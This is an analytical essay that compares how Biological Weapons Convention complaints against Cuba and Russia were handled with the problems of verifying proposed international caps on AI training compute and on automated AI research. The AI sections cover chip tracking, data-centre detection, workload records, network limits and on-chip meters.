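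Members agreed on a procedure for Article V at the 1986 and 1991 review conferences. The arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders describes it in The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022). A member sends its request to the depositary governments, Britain, Russia and the United States, which must hold an informal meeting within 30 days and a formal consultative meeting, open to all members, within 60. UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022) adds that members may also request specialised assistance, without the risk of a veto in the Security Council. Neither the 1997 meeting nor the 2022 meeting did so.

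### Cuba and the crop pest

On 21 October 1996 a single-engine aircraft that the US State Department used against drug crops flew over Cuba with permission on its way to Colombia. The pilot of a Cuban plane flying below saw it release a cloud over Matanzas province. On 18 December Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect, in the same province. It spread through western Cuba and fed on corn, beans, pumpkins and cucumbers.

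Cuba complained to American diplomats in Havana later that month. The diplomats replied in February that the pilot had seen the Cuban plane and used his smoke generator to mark his position and avoid a collision. American officials also said that the aircraft carried no spraying equipment and that its pesticide tanks held extra fuel for the long flight, as the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported. Cuba sent the UN Secretary-General a technical rebuttal in June and then asked Russia to call a consultative meeting.

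Some governments, including the United States, doubted that the BWC covered Cuba's complaint, because Article I mentions microbes and toxins but not insects. A British draft of 1969 had referred to "infestation" as well as infection, but the negotiators dropped the wording. The governments with doubts agreed to hear Cuba without settling the legal point.

British ambassador Ian Soutar chaired the meeting in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997. Cuba and the United States had 30 minutes each to present their cases. The American delegation argued that the insects could have arrived on the wind or in imported goods, because they had spread through most of the Caribbean over the previous decade. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that it had already supplied the facts, and the meeting did not pursue the request. Soutar said afterwards, in a radio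 report archived by the Federation of American Scientists, that an American plane had crossed Cuba and that Cuba had an infestation, but that the meeting could not establish a causal link between the two.

The *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some members thought the meeting had been too short to resolve everything. Governments therefore had until 27 September to send written comments, with help from their own experts. The comments are not public, and published accounts of them differ. BWPP counts 13 states, but its breakdown adds up to 14, with eleven seeing no link between the flight and the insects and three (China, North Korea and Vietnam) unable to reach a verdict. Lentzos and Littlewood (2022) cite a later count by Tucker, in which eight governments saw no link, China and Vietnam were undecided, and only North Korea supported Cuba. In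 both counts, most of the governments that replied did not believe the charge.

Soutar and his six vice-chairs still had to write a report that reflected the divided comments. On 15 December he told all members that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", citing the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

This wording was generous to Cuba. The flight's timing and the cloud were consistent with the charge, but Cuba had allowed such flights before, and the pest already lived on neighbouring islands. BWPP quotes an analyst who asked why the United States would carry out an attack in daylight, in full view of Cubans.

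Zanders notes that neither government asked for a genetic analysis of the insects, which might have shown where they came from. Cuba also did not challenge the United States to prove that the aircraft's smoke system could not have spread insects. It seemed reasonably satisfied with having had a hearing. Zanders thinks, with reason, that the meeting managed the conflict well, but it did so because Cuba was willing to let the matter rest.

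### Russia and the Ukrainian laboratories

American aid to former Soviet laboratories and scientists, meant to keep microbes and expertise from weapons makers, also reached Ukraine. In 2005 the US Defense Department and Ukraine's health ministry signed an agreement to cooperate on this work, and American money then supported dozens of Ukrainian laboratories that studied and monitored human and animal diseases. This was lawful, and Article X encourages such cooperation, but an American military agency paying for work on dangerous microbes in a country bordering Russia would look suspicious to a distrustful government.

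Russia had been making accusations against such programmes since at least the early 2000s, particularly against a public health laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to visit the laboratory, but Russia declined because such visits have no formal status under the BWC.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and took its accusations to the UN Security Council on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May. Each time, UN disarmament officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia did not ask for a consultative meeting under Article V until 29 June. Lentzos and Littlewood consider this odd, since members generally see Article V as the step before the Security Council.

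Russian diplomats set out much of their case in the Russian Federation's *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022), using documents that they said Russia had obtained during the invasion. Nearly all the evidence about Ukraine concerned activities that also have an ordinary public health explanation:

| Evidence | Russia's interpretation | Ordinary explanation |
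|---|---|---|
| US defence funding reached 30 laboratories by 2020 | The Pentagon ran a military biological network | The programme existed to keep microbes and expertise away from weapons makers |
| An institute in Odessa held 422 storage units of cholera and 32 of anthrax | Peaceful work would not need so many without mass outbreaks | A disease institute keeps a reference collection |
| Scientists studied infections in migratory birds and bats | The animals could deliver a weapon | Health services monitor diseases that animals carry across borders |
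| Ukrainian laboratories destroyed microbes after the invasion | Ukraine was hiding illegal work | The World Health Organization had advised this, to prevent an accidental release |

Russia's argument about Odessa resembles the one UNSCOM used successfully in Iraq, since both compare a stock with what lawful work would need. But UNSCOM had figures for the stock and the need, while Russia counted storage units without showing how much they contained or how many such a collection would normally hold. An institute that monitors a disease also needs samples for comparison in years when few people catch it.

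Russia also complained that the laboratories studied dangerous microbes instead of Ukraine's main health problems, such as measles and tuberculosis. But a programme set up to control dangerous microbes would be expected to study them. Russia also cited a 2015 American patent for a drone that would release infected mosquitoes, which had no evident connection with Ukraine. It argued that the device must exist because a patent requires a complete description, but an inventor can describe a machine without building it.

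Independent specialists found the evidence unconvincing. Zanders noted that many documents Russia called classified had been public for years, some on the website of the US embassy in Kyiv, and that researchers had published papers on their projects. Lentzos and Littlewood wrote that outside experts, independent media and the UN had seen no sign of anything but peaceful work. These judgements rest on documents, since nobody inspected the laboratories to check Russia's allegations. They show that Russia had not substantiated those allegations, but they cannot prove that every laboratory complied with the treaty.

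Russia made one reasonable objection, which was that the UN's assurances relied on yearly declarations by the United States and Ukraine that the UN could not verify. The same is true of every member's declarations, including Russia's, and Ukraine at least publishes its own.

### The 2022 meeting and the vote in the Security Council

The consultative meeting opened on 26 August 2022 and resumed from 5 to 9 September. Governments met in private but published more than 70 working papers, so outsiders can judge this dispute far better than Cuba's. The American delegation replied that Russia's earlier diplomatic note contained no "actual questions", only assertions and distorted accounts of documents. It also defended the 2005 agreement. Ukraine rejected the charges too. Kenneth Ward, by then a senior American envoy to the BWC, later complained in *United States Right of Reply* (2022) that Russia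 had circulated a draft "joint statement" on the first day, before hearing the answers.

Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, sorted the 90 participating states by their stated positions. Besides the United States and Ukraine, 42 states rejected Russia's charge. Eight gave Russia limited support, mostly by saying that it had a right to ask and that questions remained. The eight included Cuba and China. China went further than most by sending the United States its own list of questions. Twelve supported the treaty and its procedures without taking a side, and 25 left no public statement of their views. No government joined Russia in accusing the United States or Ukraine of a breach.

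The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) recorded only that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome. Consensus was hardly possible because both the accuser and the accused had to agree. The meeting's rules allowed a vote by special majority after a 48-hour delay, but a vote would have recorded states' opinions without adding any facts.

On 24 October Russia became the first state to invoke Article VI. Its complaint to the Security Council came with a 310-page dossier that, according to Lentzos, repeated the information Russia had already given in Geneva. At the Council's meeting on 27 October, a UN official pointed out that the BWC gives no guidance on how the Council should investigate and that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to do so. Russia proposed a commission of all 15 Council members, which would report by 30 November. The draft proposal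 did not specify who would chair the commission or how it would gather evidence.

The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour and no veto, so the proposal would have failed even without the three permanent members' opposition.

The abstaining members gave different reasons, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022). Ireland and Albania dismissed Russia's evidence. Mexico said that Russia had not supplied the evidence Article VI requires and that such an inquiry could not be completed in 28 days. Norway objected that the state making the complaint had also written the resolution. The United Arab Emirates wanted members to agree first on when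 and how to use Article VI, because any investigation would set a precedent. Lentzos concludes that 13 members thought the allegations lacked evidence, but this probably overstates their agreement, since India, Kenya and the Emirates spoke mainly about procedure or general principles.

### A hearing without fact-finders

Both complaints ended with governments judging each other's claims. No inspector examined the aircraft in 1997, and no neutral team visited the laboratories in 2022. Member states could consult their own scientists, but these states were also allies, rivals or trading partners of the countries involved. Predictably, North Korea supported Cuba and most Western governments supported the United States. Western governments were probably right both times, but a government that distrusted them had no neutral finding to rely on.

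The official reports of 1997 and 2022 share a sentence stating that the consultation was "fully in conformity" with what members had agreed about Article V. This was true of the procedure, but a report on a well-founded complaint could have included it too.

Weak accusations also carry little risk for the accuser. The governments that attend a consultative meeting share its expenses, and the BWC has no penalty for a complaint that fails. Russia lost the vote and some credibility, but it gained several public hearings. Its UN ambassador used the claims to defend the invasion, telling the Security Council in May that "only our special military operation" could prevent the activity. Other countries may be harmed more. Lentzos and Littlewood warned that if Russia persuaded people that American health aid was a treaty violation, it could damage the peaceful cooperation that many countries want.

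Punishing failed complaints would probably do more harm than good, because honest accusers often start with incomplete evidence. Ghana told the Council that an Article VI investigation should require a "compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence strong enough to justify looking further. This standard would have excluded Russia's complaint, but it might also have excluded an American complaint about Sverdlovsk in 1980. A small independent team that could quickly check a few facts would screen complaints better, but the members have not agreed to create one.

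### The Secretary-General's mechanism

The UN can also investigate through the Secretary-General's mechanism, but only when someone alleges an attack. Any UN member can report a suspected use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, and the Secretary-General can send experts without the Security Council's approval. The mechanism grew out of the UN inquiry into the unproven yellow rain charge against the Soviet Union. In December 1982 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate any possible violation of the Geneva Protocol reported by a member state, and the Security Council confirmed this role in 1988. The UN keeps lists of qualified experts and laboratories, along with guidelines for collecting samples and interviewing witnesses.

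According to BWPP, the mechanism worked best when the government that controlled the site wanted an answer. Iran let UN experts visit places that Iraq had attacked and examine wounded soldiers, and the experts repeatedly confirmed between 1984 and 1988 that Iraq was using chemical weapons. Other governments imposed no sanctions on Iraq because many of them did not want Iran to win the war. In 1992 Azerbaijan accused Armenian forces of chemical attacks, and Armenia itself asked the UN to investigate. Three experts visited two sites and found no evidence of chemical weapons, and the accusations stopped.

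Cuba could have used the mechanism in 1997. It alleged an attack on its own territory, so it could have let experts in to collect insects and examine the fields. They might have struggled to explain an infestation that was months old, but they could at least have compared the insects with those on other islands.

Russia could not use the UN Secretary-General's investigation mechanism in 2022 because it was accusing the United States and Ukraine of developing weapons. The mechanism is based on the Geneva Protocol, which covers only use, so the Secretary-General has no authority under it to send a team into a suspected weapons laboratory. When diplomats negotiated the BWC, Britain proposed that the Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, so that no veto could block the investigations. The proposal did not cover other breaches, such as secret development, and the negotiators removed the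 Secretary-General's role from the text.

A further obstacle in the Ukrainian case was that some laboratories were in territory that Russian troops had occupied. Zanders noted that UN experts could not enter these without Ukraine's permission, which he thought Ukraine was unlikely to give.

After its defeat, Russia argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)*, a paper for the review conference at the end of 2022, that only the Security Council may open an investigation of a breach, including the use of biological weapons. Under that rule, Russia or any of the other four permanent members could veto an investigation even after an attack.

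## Whether computing power is as ambiguous as biology

Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit AI by limiting computing power. Developers train a model by passing huge amounts of data through specialised chips, and measure the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. Running the finished model for users, known as inference, takes the same kind of chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit large training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide ceiling on training compute.

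If governments agreed never to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and to declare every site that holds more than a few thousand AI chips, an accuser would face the same five questions as under the BWC. But unlike Article I, the compute cap would have no purpose test. A run above the cap would be a breach even if the developer only wanted to design medicines, so nobody would have to prove intent. Like the quantity thresholds that Russia proposed for microbes, the cap would leave a gap, because it would permit a dangerous model trained with less compute.

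### Two theories of why arms control fails

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that almost all technology is dual-use, so dual use alone cannot explain why governments control some weapons and not others. They compare technologies by distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A government that lets inspectors check a widely used technology under an arms control agreement also shows them parts of its armed forces and industry that the agreement does not cover.

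Battleships had guns and armour that merchant ships lacked, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could rely on ordinary intelligence. Civilian and military nuclear technology are much harder to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But few industries use nuclear technology, and governments have accepted intrusive inspections because these reveal little else. Governments almost never reached arms control agreements on technologies that were both widely used and hard to distinguish in this way, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". They place biotechnology there from 1953 onwards, and regard the BWC as an exception that fits their theory because nobody can verify it. They expect AI to end up in the dead zone too.

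This prediction is less damaging to a compute cap than it sounds. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapon technologies and chose to leave out components such as microprocessors, so their data don't cover chips. Their argument about AI mainly concerns military software, whose purpose an outsider cannot see. Military and civilian uses can also become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos and looked different from space rockets, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

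Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, concentrate on the danger that inspection reveals too much. In their mathematical model, one state could arm in secret and another could respond with an arms race or a war. Both would gain from a deal, but the first must be better off keeping it than cheating. Without inspections, a workable deal exists only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

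The left side is what a cheater could lose. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The right side is what a cheater could gain. W is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of arming. The factor δ, which is below 1, discounts the future.

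Inspections raise τ, which makes a deal easier to keep even between enemies. They may also show the inspecting state where to strike or whom to recruit, and so weaken the inspected state if the two later fight. Sometimes no level of access is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use the access to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. This can be true only of the later years, since Iraq was still concealing its biological weapons in 1995. But fear of an enemy using the access is another reason why a state that is complying might obstruct inspectors.

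### How large a forbidden run would be

The size of a training run determines how many chips an outsider would have to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, lists the training of xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, five times the hypothetical cap.

Researchers usually count in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip. It can perform about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second in coarse 8-bit arithmetic and half as many in 16-bit. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 8×10¹⁴, or 40% of the 8-bit maximum, is a reasonable assumption for the rate that they sustain. For power, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment need about 150 MW. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements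 About AI Development*, use about 130 MW. The midpoint is 1.4 kW for each chip. If the run lasts 100 days:

1. One hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, in which one chip performs about 6.9×10²¹ operations.
2. Dividing 5×10²⁶ by that number gives about 72,000 chips.
3. At 1.4 kW each, they draw about 100 MW.

If the chips sustained only half the assumed rate, the developer would need twice as many. A violator could instead spread the work over a year and use about 20,000 chips and 28 MW, but would get the model nearly nine months later.

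Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose that the required compute falls threefold every year, with the chips unchanged:

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10²⁶ | 72,000 | 100 MW |
| 1 | 1.7×10²⁶ | 24,000 | 34 MW |
| 2 | 5.6×10²⁵ | 8,000 | 11 MW |
| 3 | 1.9×10²⁵ | 2,700 | 4 MW |
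| 4 | 6.2×10²⁴ | 900 | 1 MW |

By the second year the run would be below the cap and therefore lawful. Governments could keep the cap and accept that permitted models would become more capable each year, or they could keep lowering it and search for ever smaller sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the threshold, which would keep the rule relevant but make it harder to check. Better chips would add to the problem. Scher and Thiergart expect performance per watt to grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which would reduce the second year's 11 MW to a little over 4 MW.

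Real progress is less regular than the table. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes one sudden jump. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text (pre-training), then on particular tasks (post-training). Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods that improved models' reasoning and cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could then match one that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, although OpenAI very probably trained it with less compute.

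A cap set between the two would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Larger training runs had already given disappointing results before GPT-5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

Compute still matters despite these examples. Epoch argued that OpenAI had scaled up post-training on a smaller model partly because competitors left it no time to do so on a larger one, and Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. A developer with the new methods and a larger run should still do better than one with the methods alone. A cap on compute would therefore probably slow the most capable projects at any given time, but it could not guarantee that models below the cap were safe.

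Even counting operations raises a legal question. Epoch notes that a large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and that it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger. An agreement that left this open would encourage developers to train in stages, each under the cap. The question resembles the BWC's unsettled line between research and development, but negotiators could settle it in advance by defining what counts.

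### What outsiders could observe

A violator needs chips, which are much easier to trace than microbes. A laboratory can grow tonnes of bacteria from a single sample, so inspectors who count its stocks today learn little about what it will hold next month. Chips cannot copy themselves, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe in *How to Catch a GPU* how few companies their production depends on. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-speed memory these chips use. Inspectors at a handful of factories could in principle register every new AI chip, but nobody could list every laboratory able to grow a dangerous organism.

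The chips that already exist are harder to track. Epoch has counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China in general. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, smaller known companies and unknown owners hold the remaining 3.4 million. They think hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch has located only 15% of all the chips. It looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so a government with spies and satellites should do better.

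Some chips are lost to smuggling between the factory and the data centre. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. In an April 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Isabel Juniewicz estimated that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of all Chinese compute and enough for nine simultaneous runs of 72,000 chips each. Trade records give the estimate some support. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

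UNSCOM similarly compared invoices when it looked for Iraq's growth medium. A gap in such records suggests that goods moved secretly, but it does not show where they are. The comparison with a treaty is also imperfect, because the smugglers were evading one country's export rules and nobody registered each chip at the factory. A tracking system could prevent most new losses, but it would not find the chips that had already disappeared.

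Inspectors could also look for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, mainly because of their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. The 100 MW run is ten times that threshold, but by the third year of the table the same capability would fit in a site that satellites might miss. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of an agreement, which are tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones. Their analysis covers only what is technically possible and assumes that governments will cooperate, which the BWC's history gives little reason to expect.

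A violator need not put all the chips in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single one was large enough, according to Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, quoted in the reference notes *GPT-4.5*. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. Fifteen such groups would be enough for the example, and each would draw about 7 MW, below the satellite threshold. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding buildings. But OpenAI was working openly and had fast links between its clusters. Fifteen secret sites with slower connections would probably lose efficiency, need more chips and employ more people who might talk.

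Teague and colleagues examined a more unusual hiding place, the seabed, where cold water would carry away the heat. Microsoft sank a capsule of 864 servers off Orkney in 2018 and recovered it two years later. The capsule drew 240 kW, about a four-hundredth of what the forbidden run would need. Undersea cables could power a much larger site, but technicians could not easily reach it for repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, and many common faults need someone to unplug a part by hand. If faults rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 72,000 would stop about every 40 minutes.

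The builder of an undersea site would also need capsules from shipyards that satellites can watch, and one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships able to lay the power cable. Teague and colleagues consider undersea sites less likely than underground ones or data centres disguised as ordinary industry. Biopreparat used that kind of disguise, and a factory that already uses a lot of electricity would be a good place to hide a data centre.

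### Which lawful explanations would fit

A large site full of chips would not prove a breach, because the agreement would allow most uses of them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that even OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest belongs to cloud customers, smaller companies, governments and scientists, any of whom could have a good reason to own thousands of chips.

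By Vaynman and Volpe's measures, military and civilian uses of the chips themselves are very hard to tell apart. A fermenter making vaccine needs a different culture before it can make a weapon, and a careful inspector might find traces of the change. A data centre can switch from answering users' questions to training a model by loading different software. An accused government could truthfully show visitors a busy chatbot service, much as Biopreparat could show them medicine.

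Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Software that also reads network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but in settings where nobody was trying to deceive it. A violator could disguise the pattern, for example by running other jobs at the same time, and nobody has systematically tested the software against such tactics.

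The trend towards post-training makes the distinction between training and inference even less clear. Much of post-training consists of letting the model attempt tasks and then adjusting it according to the results. The attempts are inference, so a site that claimed to be serving customers could be generating training data for a forbidden model while the adjustments took place elsewhere.

A developer could also say that it had trained the model before the agreement began, so an inspector who found an oversized model on a server would need to know when it was made. Epoch AI dates the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, to February 2025, and extrapolates to about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A cap at that level would forbid what many companies already do as ordinary business, and it would have to deal with the models that already exist.

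### What evidence could decide

Inspectors would need to show that particular chips had or had not performed a particular calculation. They would have more ways of doing this than laboratory inspectors, because computers can record their own work exactly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe security features inside chips, devices attached to their cables, and sensors that measure things like power use, as well as whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think any one of these, fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself, but warn that violators could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve a list of open problems.

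Chip tracking is the closest to being ready. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start visiting declared sites, counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in. A later version might work remotely, with chips answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in a chip's reply would limit how far it could be from each server. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Both versions would show where a chip is but would not show what it is calculating.

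**Workload records** address that question. The operator would log each job and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run. UNSCOM accounted for growth medium in a similar way, but the margin for error here is much smaller, since Iraq had imported nearly 200 times what its hospitals used in a year. Under the assumptions above, a run at the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 35 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so its records would have to account for more than 96% of them. A site with 500,000 chips would have to account for more than 99%. If governments cut the cap ninefold after two years to keep pace with better methods, even the smaller site would have to account for all but about 0.4% of its chip-hours.

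A cluster's operator could exaggerate how much computing a lawful job needed and use the difference for something else. Inspectors could guard against this by repeating part of the declared work on their own machines and comparing the results. They would need computers that both sides trusted with secret code and data, and nobody has built such a facility. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to fool this check as an unsolved problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, proposes recording all the traffic that enters or leaves a cluster. Inspectors could check the operator's claims against these recordings, but only for clusters they know about.

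**Network limits** would try to make training physically impractical instead of detecting it. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange corrections to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections can be about a terabyte. Chips that answer users mostly send text, which is much smaller. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Operators could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The draft superintelligence treaty includes such limits.

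Such limits would give permitted uses of data centres a visible form of their own, roughly as silos did for missiles. They would also burden anyone who wants to train a large but lawful model or run a scientific simulation across thousands of chips, so some sites would need exemptions, and inspectors would have to monitor those sites in other ways. New methods that let distant chips train a model with less communication would weaken the limits further. The limits might also do little to restrict the practice runs of post-training, because those runs mostly produce text.

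**On-chip checks** would give the strongest evidence and are the furthest from use. A meter inside the chip could count operations and stop the chip at a licensed total. H100s already have such counters, but their designers meant them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Other designs spread thousands of small locks across the chip or put a separate supervising processor beside it in a sealed case that reveals tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and about four more years to get enough new chips into use. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the supervising processor, and think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

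The delay matters because compute requirements are falling. If they kept falling threefold a year, then after five and a half years, the shortest period in the estimate Ansari cites, today's largest run would need fewer than 200 chips. Few governments would believe they could find every group of chips that small. The meters would still count operations in a cluster of any size, but a violator could collect older chips without meters, and inspectors would again have to search for hidden hardware.

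Insiders decided the most important biological cases, and they might do so with computing too. Training a model on 72,000 chips involves engineers, technicians and suppliers, and some of them would understand what they were doing. A government could tell most of them that the work was lawful, as the Soviet Union did. That might be easier with computing, since a technician who replaces faulty cables need not know what the chips are calculating. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to start, but how well the programmes worked would depend on how many people knew the truth and how loyal they were to the government.

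### What the checks would give away

Drug makers objected to BWC inspections to protect their trade secrets, and AI companies have at least as much to protect. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and data centres also hold customers' data and sometimes military work. Full access to the code and records would make cheating hard, but it would also give a rival government what it most wants to steal. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, neither side could then safely sign a deal.

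Compute may be easier to inspect without exposing secrets than a vaccine plant, where an inspector usually has to see the process to judge it. Inspectors can count chips, measure their power and limit their connections without seeing the code. Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and want devices that analyse sensitive data without releasing it. If this works, inspections could make violations much more likely to be detected, with little loss of security for the inspected state. That combination has been rare in arms control, and it is the best argument for expecting compute limits to do better than the BWC. For now it depends mostly on devices that nobody has built or tested against a hostile government. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not hidden a way in them to steal data or switch off the chips.

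Even if no code leaks, a register of chips is sensitive because it is also a list of targets for sabotage or air strikes. Teague and colleagues mention proposals for deterring a rival's AI projects, and these proposals depend on locating the rival's computers. A government that feared attack might hide a lawful data centre, and other governments would take the secrecy as evidence of cheating. The duty to declare large sites would help, because failing to declare one would be a breach whatever the chips were doing.

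### How long a case would take and what could follow

A 100-day training run gives inspectors much less time than the biological cases took. UNSCOM needed nearly four years after seeing Al Hakam to obtain an admission, and scientists took 15 years to establish what had happened at Sverdlovsk, where pathologists had kept tissue that still contained the evidence. A training run leaves almost no comparable evidence apart from electricity bills and logs that the operator controls. Someone can copy the finished model to another country within hours, and inspectors who arrived in the fourth month might find the operator using the chips to answer customers' questions. Useful evidence would therefore have to come from monitoring that was already in place when the run began.

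To keep doubts from becoming disputes, the draft superintelligence treaty requires owners to switch off chips if its supervising body decides that the available checks cannot provide enough assurance about them. Inspectors must then confirm that the chips stay off, which is easier than confirming that they are doing only what their owner claims. Under the BWC, a laboratory keeps operating even if nobody can clear it of suspicion. The option of shutting down what cannot be verified is probably the biggest advantage that compute has over biology, because a government could not close its vaccine plants for as long as suspicion lasted without endangering its people.

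But switching off a large data centre would cost its owner a great deal of money, and a government that had decided to cheat could refuse. Other governments could then stop its supply of new chips, which would work somewhat like the embargo on Iraq. This would hurt China, which still depends partly on smuggled chips. It would threaten the United States less, because American companies design many of the leading chips and most of the factories and machines behind them are in friendly countries.

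## Whether AI research is as ambiguous as biology

A cap on training compute would leave researchers free to look for methods that need less of it. Governments that wanted to slow AI progress might therefore sign a second agreement forbidding automated AI development, in which AI models do most of the work of making better AI models, from writing the code to running the experiments. The boundary between forbidden and lawful work would be less clear than under the cap, because the same scientists, code and chips can be used for either.

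*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict research as well as compute. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think a halt would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size could come with little warning and make a permitted cluster of chips dangerous.

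### Where forbidden research would begin

The draft agreement restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make compliance harder to verify. Examples are better training methods for general-purpose models, methods for training them on scattered chips outside monitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. An international office would divide restricted research into a controlled class, which it would monitor, and a prohibited class, and could revise these classifications as the science changed.

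Unlike Article I of the BWC, the MIRI draft would judge work mainly by what it leads to, not by its purpose. An accuser would not have to prove intent but would have to forecast the work's effects. A team that trains a model to read X-rays may find a method that improves every other kind of model, and can honestly say that it did not expect this. Scher (2026), one of the drafters, accepts in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

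An agreement would also have to define "automated". Many programmers already let AI tools check their code for errors, and few governments would want to ban that. At the other extreme, a model might choose the question, design the experiment and interpret the result without supervision. The agreement would have to set a limit between the two that an inspector could recognise. If it required a person to approve each step, a company could comply by having one employee approve everything without reviewing it. If it limited the share of code that models write, it would not regulate who decides what to try.

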